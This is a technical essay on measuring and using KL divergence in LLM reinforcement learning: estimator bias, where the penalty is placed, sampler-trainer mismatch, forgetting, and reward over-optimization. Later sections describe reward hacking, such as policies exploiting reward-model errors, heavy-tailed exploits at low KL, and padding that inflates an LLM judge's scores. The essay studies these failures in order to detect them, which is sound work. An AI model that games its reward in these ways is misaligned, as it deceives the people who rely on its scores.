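| k3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is the gradient of the policy's log-probability. In the example, this gradient is 0.1 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no", so its average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average is zero for any policy because its probabilities sum to one. The logged KL is correct, but it rises as if β were zero, and raising β only adds noise to the updates.

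With k3 in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign. The policy gives "no" a much lower probability than the reference model does, so the k3 penalty on "no" is large (2.391). Subtracting that penalty from the reward makes "no" even less likely, which moves the policy further from the reference model. In this two-answer case, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model at every probability except exactly 50%.

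GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. Its slope of 0.400 is the slope of *forward* KL, so the penalty pushes the policy in the right direction, but about twice as hard as the true reverse KL would. The slopes nearly agree closer to the reference model. At 55%, they are 0.0500 for forward KL and 0.0497 for reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, where the policy equals the reference model. This shared minimum probably explains why GRPO can train stably with a biased gradient.

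A third estimator, k2, which is half the square of log r, has the opposite fault. It averages 0.285 in the example, well below the true KL, but using it in the loss gives exactly the right slope, 0.198. A trainer could reasonably use k2 for the penalty and record k3 or the exact KL for monitoring.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used fresh samples for each update and subtracted the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

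With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 it performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

The other two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were both stable, but k1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2% on two math tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on math and 3.7% on the science subjects. Shah and colleagues also compared entropy and forward KL between the two placements, but neither explained the difference in scores. Their results support k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss, but don't show that every run needs a penalty. A lower β gave higher scores in both placements, and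 in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best.

The KL penalty was more useful when the responses came from older weights. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using responses generated by weights up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient in that setting, so we could not have predicted from theory alone which ones would work.

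However, moving k1 into the reward can cause problems in a standard GRPO run. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation distorts the penalty. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and their KLs are 2, 3, 2 and 3 nats. With β = 0.05, the rewards after the penalty are 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.85. After normalization, the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong. A β of 0.0005 would give the same advantages, apart from the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Yao and colleagues saw training collapse when the penalty was in the reward. Shah and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so their earlier result is consistent with this one.

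GRPO's usual placement of the KL penalty in the loss has a different weakness in long responses. It doesn't account for how an early token affects the KL of later tokens by changing which tokens follow. For example, a policy might begin its answer with a word that commits it to an unusual style. That word may be only slightly less likely under the reference model than under the policy, while the next 200 tokens are much less likely. The penalty on the first word doesn't include the KL of those later tokens. Yao and colleagues correct this by computing the advantages from the original rewards, then subtracting from each token's advantage β times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response. In their main experiments on math, this raised pass@16 and kept the policy closer to the reference model than penalties in the loss did.

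The best estimator can also change when the model doesn't write one token at a time. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several passes, to solve Sudoku puzzles. Such models have no simple next-token probabilities, so the researchers applied each estimator to an approximate log-probability for the entire response. The reward stayed low with k3 and collapsed to zero with k1, while training with k2 succeeded. Over an entire response r can be extremely large, which makes k3 a poor choice even though its average is correct in theory.

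### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The calculations so far assume that the logged probabilities are those of the policy that wrote the tokens. This isn't quite true when a separate inference engine, rather than the training engine, generates the responses. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, explains that the two engines add numbers in different orders. Computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the same weights give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two engines.

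Li and colleagues measured the gap between sampler and trainer on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It was below 0.001 nats per token when the sampler used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and about 0.02 when it used the 8-bit format FP8. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the KL between sampler and trainer stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a correction for the mismatch.

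These errors affect the KL to the reference model most when its two log-probabilities come from different engines. The KL should be zero at the first step of a run. But if the policy's log-probabilities come from an FP8 sampler and the reference model's come from the trainer, the logged KL starts at about 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats for a 500-token response. A team could then conclude that the policy had moved far from the reference model when training had not yet changed it.

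Recomputing both log-probabilities in the trainer removes that error, but the tokens still come from the sampler. Suppose the trainer's policy assigns "no" a probability of 10% and the sampler assigns it 11%. Then k1 averages 0.346 and k3 averages 0.391, while the true KL is 0.368. The difference between the two estimators is the average of r minus 1, which would be zero if the tokens came from the trainer's policy. Logging both is therefore a way to check for this mismatch with little extra compute, although the average of r is noisy when the policy and reference model are far apart.

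Sampling settings can cause much larger errors than rounding. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. In the example, a top-p of 0.85 would discard "no", so every sampled token would be "yes". The logged estimate would then always be 0.588 with k1 or 0.143 with k3, with no variation to indicate a problem. Li and colleagues list two other easy-to-miss causes of error. Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens, and filtering responses by reward leaves a batch that no longer represents the policy.

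A small average gap between the inference engine's log-probabilities and the trainer's can hide large errors on a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one of which used an inference engine that matched the trainer exactly. With an ordinary engine, the average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could reach 1 nat. The matched run kept its training reward around 0.93. In an unmatched run that recomputed log-probabilities in the trainer, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the k1 and k3 estimates between the current and previous policy stayed nearly flat. Positive and negative values of k1 can also cancel in a batch average. It is therefore worth logging the largest gap in each batch as well as the mean.

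Large gaps are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly tiny differences between the engines with a dense model, but a long tail of large ones with a mixture-of-experts model. A small rounding error can change which subnetworks process a token, and the effect carries through the later layers.

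A more precise number format can reduce the gap. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the mismatch over whole responses grew with length under BF16 and was about 24 times smaller under FP16, another 16-bit format with finer rounding. In their runs, the mismatch consistently grew before training collapsed.

Matching the engines exactly removes the problem but slows training. When Jiang matched them for a 35-billion-parameter model, each step took 25% longer and there was no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. Fifty steps may be too few to judge, because in one mixture-of-experts comparison from the zero-mismatch study, the unmatched run began to deteriorate only after step 280.

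Old weights are a separate source of disagreement. Some systems keep generating responses while the trainer updates the weights, so the sampler falls behind. Li and colleagues separate the two sources by computing one extra log-probability in the trainer, using the sampler's weights:

$$\log p_\theta - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

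Here q is the sampler's probability for a token, p_θ is the trainer's with current weights, and p_old is the trainer's with the sampler's weights. In the experiments, the numerical error stayed roughly constant, while the lag grew by two orders of magnitude when the sampler kept its initial weights for 40 steps. This distinction affects which correction to use. With an FP8 sampler, a correction called score centering matched ordinary training at 46.5% accuracy, but with old weights it reached only 12.2%. Adding importance weights, which adjust for how much more likely each token is under the trainer than under the sampler, raised accuracy with old weights to 32.0%.

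### Making KL figures comparable between runs

A team that wants to compare KL between runs, or with a published figure, can use the following checklist.

- Write down the formula, including the direction, the estimator and the exact reference checkpoint. If the run replaces its reference model partway through, mark the step on the plot and keep a second curve against the original.
- Measure KL on a fixed set of held-out prompts as well as on the training batch. Generate new responses from each policy at temperature 1, without top-p or filtering.
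- Report nats per response and nats per token, along with the average response length. State whether the per-token figure gives equal weight to every token or to every response.
- Score both models in the same engine, with the same number format and the original token IDs. Before the first update, check that the KL is zero.
- For comparisons that matter, compute the exact KL at each sampled prefix. If that is too expensive, log k1 and k3 together and investigate any persistent gap between their averages.
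- Log the mean and largest gap between sampler and trainer under a separate name. If the sampler's weights can be out of date, log the policy lag too.
- Record β and whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward. To test whether the penalty works, run two short trainings from the same checkpoint, one with β ten times as large. The KL should grow more slowly in that run.
- Estimate how much KL arises by chance. Li and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same settings and used the KL between them as a noise floor. A team can similarly repeat one configuration with different random seeds and compare the resulting KLs to the reference model. A difference between two methods means little if it is no larger than the difference between seeds.

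## Interpreting the KL divergence to the reference model

Even a correct KL estimate is hard to interpret, because it measures how much the policy's responses have changed but not whether the change is good. Suppose a reference model checks its arithmetic in 20% of its answers, and after training the policy checks it in all of them. The KL divergence from this change is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats per response. It would be the same if the policy had instead gone from ending 20% of its answers with a flattering remark to ending all of them that way.

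Trainers nevertheless use KL to judge whether the model is losing old skills and whether the policy has started to exploit errors in the reward. The evidence on lost skills is more recent and more favorable to KL.

### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old performance, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much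 more. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so KL was only a measurement in this study.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This required many runs trained to convergence, so they used a small image classifier. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could reach full accuracy in many ways, much as a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Each method produced about 500 checkpoints. The researchers fitted the loss of accuracy on clothing as a quadratic function of each candidate quantity.

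| Change from the starting model | Share of variance in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

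Runs of both methods fell on a single curve when plotted against forward KL, and so did fine-tuning runs with two different sets of labels. In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. The fit may also be weaker because runs with the same KL damaged different skills.

Most training logs record reverse KL, which did nearly as well as forward KL in the classifier. Forward KL grows as the policy stops giving answers that the reference model often gave, so a team that uses it can expect it to keep rising after accuracy has almost stopped improving.

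### The oracle test

KL and forgetting could be correlated because longer or more aggressive training raises both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a fine-tuning set to keep KL as low as possible. For each digit, they took the starting model's label probabilities, removed the wrong labels and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. If the model gave an even digit the label 0 with probability 0.3, the label 4 with probability 0.2 and odd labels otherwise, the new training labels would be 0 in 60% of cases and 4 in 40%. Reverse KL to the starting model would then be 0.69 nats. Labeling every even digit 0, as one of the ordinary fine-tuning sets did, would give 1.20 nats.

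Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. In a related test, fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning reproduced that network's trade-off between accuracy on the new and old tasks. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the network's final distribution than on the algorithm that produced it. The oracle result is stronger evidence than the curve fits because the researchers chose the labels for their low KL. However, it comes only from the image classifier, and nobody can write down the corresponding oracle for open-ended text.

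Reinforcement learning probably stays closer to the starting model because it trains on that model's own responses. In the chemistry experiment, GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers reached good accuracy with little KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and a preference method, which used responses from other sources, diverged more for the same accuracy. Training on wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

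The same paper proves that, for a pass-or-fail reward, the always-correct policy closest to the starting model keeps that model's relative probabilities among correct answers. The reverse KL to this policy follows from the proof:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = -\ln p$$

If the starting model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, reaching certain success requires a KL divergence of at least −ln p. That is 0.1 nats if the model already succeeds 90% of the time, 0.7 nats at 50% and 4.6 nats at 1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore stay close to the starting model when it strengthens a skill the model mostly has, but not when the task is nearly new. Policy-gradient training reaches the closest policy that always succeeds only under conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy, so real runs may move further than this minimum.

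### Why new prompts might reveal damage to old skills

It may seem odd that KL on chemistry questions could predict the loss of coding skill. The connection is that one set of weights produces both kinds of answer. Near the starting weights, KL on any set of prompts is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers to those prompts. New-task and old-task KL involve the same δ but different matrices.

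Suppose a model has two weights. On old prompts, the KL to the reference model has a curvature of 1 in both weights. On new prompts, the curvature is 1 in the first weight but only 0.01 in the second. Changing the first weight by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.02 nats on both sets of prompts. Changing the second weight by 2 also gives 0.02 nats on the new prompts, but it gives 2 nats on the old ones, a hundred times as much as the first change.

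Kumar and colleagues measure this difference with a *transfer coefficient*. It is the largest ratio of the curvature on old inputs to the curvature on the inputs where drift is measured, taken over the directions in which training moves the weights. In the example it is 100. To second order, the drift on old inputs is at most this coefficient times the measured drift. If training moves the weights in a direction that doesn't change the model's outputs on the measured inputs, the coefficient can be infinite, and the measured drift then puts no limit on the drift on old inputs.

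This helps explain how the classifier runs could fall on one curve. They shared a starting network, a new task and an old task, so the ratio of drift on the new task to drift on the old one may have been similar across runs. Shenfeld and colleagues found some direct evidence of such a link, since training steps that changed KL more on the digits also tended to point more closely in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. But they write that the mechanism remains unknown. A team that fits a curve while teaching a model chemistry has no reason to expect it to predict forgetting when the same model learns to navigate a map.

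### What later work does to the forgetting law

None of the later studies repeats the original experiment on a large scale. Several test a KL penalty instead, but KL divergence could predict forgetting even if penalizing it is not a good way to prevent forgetting.

Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence. Their bound on forgetting uses KL measured on the earlier tasks, and they accept KL measured on the current task as a substitute only if the tasks are similar. Their evidence includes GRPO runs with and without a penalty on current-task KL. The table gives average accuracy immediately after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence.

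| Model | KL penalty | Right after each task | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |

These figures fit the paper's conclusion that the penalty restricts learning without reliably improving final accuracy. But the drop after each task was smaller with the penalty in both models. In the smaller model, this may be partly because it learned less with the penalty and so had less to lose. That doesn't explain the larger model's smaller drop well, since it learned almost as much with the penalty as without it.

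The same study measured KL on earlier tasks for its own method, which restricts changes to weights that moved a lot in previous tasks. KL was much lower with this method than with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and the drop in the 4-billion-parameter model was 2.4 points instead of 14.1. This supports measuring KL on old prompts. The paper limits the law in theory but doesn't refute it as an empirical pattern, because it doesn't plot forgetting against KL on new prompts.

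The tasks also help explain why these models forgot more than those in *RL's Razor*. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that the models were unlikely to know. The 2-billion-parameter model initially solved only 1.65% of the navigation problems. By the formula above, training it to solve every problem with certainty would require an average KL divergence of at least 4.1 nats.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar contrast with almost the same image data as the original classifier. Their network first learned only clothing, so it started near chance (52.4%) at telling even digits from odd ones. GRPO raised this accuracy to 98.7%, but accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old skills. The law might still hold here if KL was also large, but the paper doesn't report KL on the digits.

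In the same paper's larger experiments, penalizing KL on the training prompts had inconsistent effects. On a medical question-answering task, the penalty reduced a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's worst drop on any outside benchmark from 67% to 36%, and a small InternVL model's from 57% to 26%. But a small Gemma model's worst drop was 13% without the penalty and 53% with it. Most of these configurations had only one run, so some of the variation may be chance. A team could not assume from these results that a KL penalty had protected every skill.

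A curve that accurately predicts average forgetting could still miss large losses on individual benchmarks, which limits what a team can learn from the law, even if the law is correct. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to compare, 20 lost less than 5% on average across the outside benchmarks but more than 20% on the worst one.

Kumar and colleagues provide good evidence that drift on one set of inputs can indicate drift on another. They penalized changes in the model's predictions on random token sequences, using a distance between average token embeddings in place of KL. In the image classifier, the analogous penalty on random inputs kept accuracy on clothing at 86.4%, compared with 86.6% from replaying real clothing images. In vision-language models of three sizes trained on three tasks, the random-token penalty kept the worst benchmark drop between 0.1% and 9.1%. The random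 inputs had nothing in common with the protected skills, but many of the same weight changes apparently affected both. New-task prompts may reveal fewer of those changes. According to the paper's theory, random inputs can't protect skills so close to the new task that learning it requires changing them.

### On-policy training without a small KL

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's own responses is enough to prevent forgetting. They compared GRPO with *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and the original learns to match the copy's probabilities at every token. Both methods train on responses the model has just generated.

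After the first of four training stages, self-distillation with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition math and GRPO scored 44.7%. By the end of the fourth, self-distillation had fallen to 34.4% on math and to 9.9% on tool use, where the starting model had scored 48.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. A version of self-distillation whose teacher updated gradually collapsed after the third stage.

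This contradicts the simple explanation that on-policy data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't contradict the KL law. Self-distillation also changed the weights and the meaning of the responses more than GRPO did. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher with extra information will generally move the model further in KL than is necessary to reach the same success rate. For example, the teacher may favor one style of reasoning when many others also lead to the right answer. But Wang and colleagues assume the KL law when they predict that this excess KL will lead to more forgetting, and their experiments don't show how closely KL tracks forgetting.

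The results by benchmark are harder to reconcile with a single KL value. Performance mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to the training data or very different from it, and fell most on tasks in between. Training on math with a frozen teacher raised tool-use accuracy from 48.9% to 52.1% and lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. The policy had only one KL value on the math prompts, so that value could not have predicted both changes and could at best have predicted an average.

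Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study forgetting in a mathematical model with two kinds of behavior, old and new. Let β be the probability of old behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimizes a forward KL from those examples to the model. If the two kinds of behavior never overlap and the model already represents new behavior correctly, its loss is

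$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\beta) = -\ln(1-\beta)$$

The loss is 0.69 when old behavior has a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when it has a probability of 0.1. It reaches zero only when old behavior disappears. If old examples make up 5% of the training data, the best value of β becomes 0.05. A reverse-KL objective can preserve old behavior at any chosen level, but only because the target distribution includes it at that level. Training then changes the form of the old behavior only to the extent that it overlaps with the new behavior.

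The KL in these results compares the model with a training target, so it isn't the KL on a team's dashboard. The mathematical model also has no prompts, so it can't show whether drift on new prompts indicates drift on old ones. These results neither support nor contradict the law directly, but they limit a common conclusion drawn from it, because reverse-KL training retains old behavior only when some part of the target includes that behavior.

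### Can similar KL values hide different losses?

*Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. They fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models on recorded sessions of software agents and measured forward KL on held-out sessions of the same kind. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several more cautious methods, including their own, PG-SFT, which trains more strongly on turns that become much more predictable when the model is given the next action.

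The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B. The last column adds up three tests of other skills: science questions, function calling and code generation.

| Training method | Forward KL, nats per token | Software problems solved, of 89 | Other problems solved, of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 322 |
| Proximal fine-tuning, which limits each update | 0.0026 | 53 | 317 |
| Fixed training strength | 0.0057 | 50 | 326 |
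| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 322 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 279 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0732 | 59 | 281 |

Li and colleagues stress that KL doesn't determine retention. The penalty cut KL by about 40% but didn't prevent the loss of any old skills. PG-SFT and training at a fixed strength had similar KL, but PG-SFT solved 150 science questions and 61 coding problems, while fixed-strength training solved 140 and 72.

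The totals fit the law better than this discussion suggests. All three methods with a KL below 0.01 stayed within five problems of the starting model, while both with a KL above 0.04 lost more than 40. In a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the penalty reduced KL from 0.245 to 0.111 and raised the total from 257 to 303, close to the starting model's 325, but it also cut the number of software problems solved from 31 to 16. These results support using KL as a rough warning, but it is less useful for choosing between methods with similar values. There are too few runs to tell whether individual differences of about ten problems per test are real.

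A low KL didn't guarantee progress on the new task either. After proximal fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a KL of only 0.0014 nats per token, but it solved 12 software problems, compared with 18 before training. That difference could be noise. Even so, a KL this small per token could allow a large change in what the agent does over a whole session. The sessions averaged about 46 assistant turns, so at 100 tokens per turn, the KL would add up to about 6 nats per session.

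### Reward over-optimization

Researchers have long used KL to measure how hard a policy has optimized its reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They optimized responses against each proxy and plotted both scores against the square root of KL. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

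They used two methods of optimization. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights, while *best-of-n* sampling generated n responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of KL, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β depended on the method and the proxy reward model, and β here is unrelated to the KL penalty. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at ln d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Because the coefficients change with the reward model, a KL limit tuned for one reward model may be far too high or too low for another. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, and acted much like stopping the run earlier.

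Two policies with the same KL can differ in how much they have optimized the reward, because best-of-n changes responses only by selecting on reward, while reinforcement learning can also make changes unrelated to reward. The KL of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and close to this when ties are rare. With n = 26, it is about 2.3 nats. If reward scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen response scores about 2.0 standard deviations above average, close to the maximum of 2.1 that any policy could gain with that KL. A policy that starts every answer with "Sure", when the reference model did so only 10% of the time, also has a KL of 2.3 nats, but its reward may not have changed at all. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

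*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that true quality also rises and then falls in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Quality deteriorated over a wide range of KL values, often before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

### A large exploit can have a small KL

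A policy can also gain a lot of proxy reward with very little KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL while being no more useful than the starting model.

The argument relies on a policy that occasionally gives an extreme response. Suppose the policy gives a response with a mistaken reward of R once in every R attempts. Such responses add 1 point to the average reward, however large R is. The KL depends on how rare they are under the reference model. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model gives such a response with probability 1/R², and a lighter tail, where the probability is e^−R.

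| Mistaken reward R | How often the policy gives the response | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the lighter tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.145 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.992 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain needs less and less KL as the errors become more extreme. With the lighter tail, the KL approaches 1 nat. A KL penalty can therefore discourage exploits of lighter-tailed errors, but it eventually has almost no effect on exploits of heavy-tailed ones. A penalty based on the χ² divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would still have an effect, because the divergence stays between 0.8 and 1 in all three heavy-tailed cases. In their experiments, χ² penalties generally prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties did.

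The proof shows what a suitable policy could do, but not that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error. A team with an unbounded reward should still look at its highest-scoring responses as well as the average.

Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tail problem but not ordinary exploitation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a framework in which language models score responses against separate criteria. The combined score lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge Gemini-3-Flash recognized 70% of the brief responses but only 14% of the verbose ones. It also scored responses 0.17 too high on average.

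A policy trained against that judge could probably lengthen its answers with little risk of a penalty. KL would measure the change in length the same way whether the extra text was useful or padding. Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in score only while the KL per response stayed small.

### Calibrating KL for a particular run

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to compute KL on prompts that exercise the old skills. Before training, the team can sample a few hundred responses to these prompts from the reference model and store their log-probabilities. At each checkpoint, it computes the policy's log-probabilities for the same responses and subtracts them from the stored ones. The average difference per response estimates forward KL, and no new responses need to be generated. The team should plot this estimate separately for each skill.

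KL on the new task is still useful when the team can't list the skills it wants to protect. In that case, the team should run a broad set of old-skill tests at several early checkpoints and plot both the average and the worst change against KL. If the points from different learning rates fall on one curve, the team can use KL to help decide when to rerun the expensive tests. The team needs to plot a new curve if it changes the base model, task or training method.

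To detect over-optimization, the team should plot the reward and an independent judge's score against KL, using the same held-out prompts for both. Rao and Callison-Burch found that two judges from different model families agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria for research reports, so the errors a policy could exploit would differ somewhat between the two. If the reward keeps rising with KL while the independent judge's score levels off or falls, the point where this begins is a reasonable place to stop. That point will change with the reward model. It can also be hard to see when a controller adjusts the penalty to hold KL constant, because quality can then keep falling while KL stays the same.

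## Judging preference training by held-out accuracy

When the reward rises but an independent judge's score falls, the reward model is part of the cause, and it is better to detect this before the run. The usual check is held-out accuracy, which measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, using pairs they have already compared. It is easy to measure, and public benchmarks use it to rank reward models. But the pairs are fixed, and nobody chose their responses based on reward model scores. During training, the reward model has to score the policy's own responses, which keep shifting toward ones that score higher.

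### One benchmark score, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and tests how well scores on it predict a reward model's usefulness. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

One test used best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks: Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average score across the tasks. The researchers chose a fairly weak generator because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

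They also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model line as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same line, weak models, including some trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
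| Same line, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different line (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. All three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was a poor match even though it shares a base model with Tulu. Three runs are limited evidence for a general rule, though Malik and colleagues saw the same gap with a weaker KL penalty.

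Among the nine reward models in the top row, higher benchmark scores did not go with better PPO results (the correlation, calculated from the published scores, is −0.26). The correlation over all 17 runs is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst run. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model but can't rank the decent ones for PPO. The published PPO results also come from the best checkpoint across several settings, which would hide any decline after the peak.

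### Why accuracy predicts selection better than training

Best-of-16 uses only the order of the reward model's scores, and it can make a response at most 16 times as common. The benchmark's task, picking one good response out of four, is nearly the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and it can make a rare response common.

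Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 0.9, and a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which is worthless but gets a score of 1. If one in a thousand test responses is the worthless one, the average error is 0.001, and the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. In best-of-16, the worthless response appears among the candidates for 1.6% of prompts, so the average true reward falls by at most 0.014. But a policy trained on the same scores without limit would end up giving the worthless response every time, earning a true reward of 0 when 0.9 was available.

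The difference between the best true reward available and what the policy earns is its regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) give the general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret. As with new prompts, a guarantee needs a limit c on how many times more common any response can become than in the data. If the average error is ε, the average score of any allowed policy is then wrong by at most cε. Compared with the best allowed policy,

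$$\text{regret} \le 2c\,\varepsilon$$

For best-of-16 on the generator's own responses, c is 16 and the limit in the example is 0.032. For a policy that could learn to always write the worthless response, c is at least 1,000 and the limit is too loose to rule anything out.

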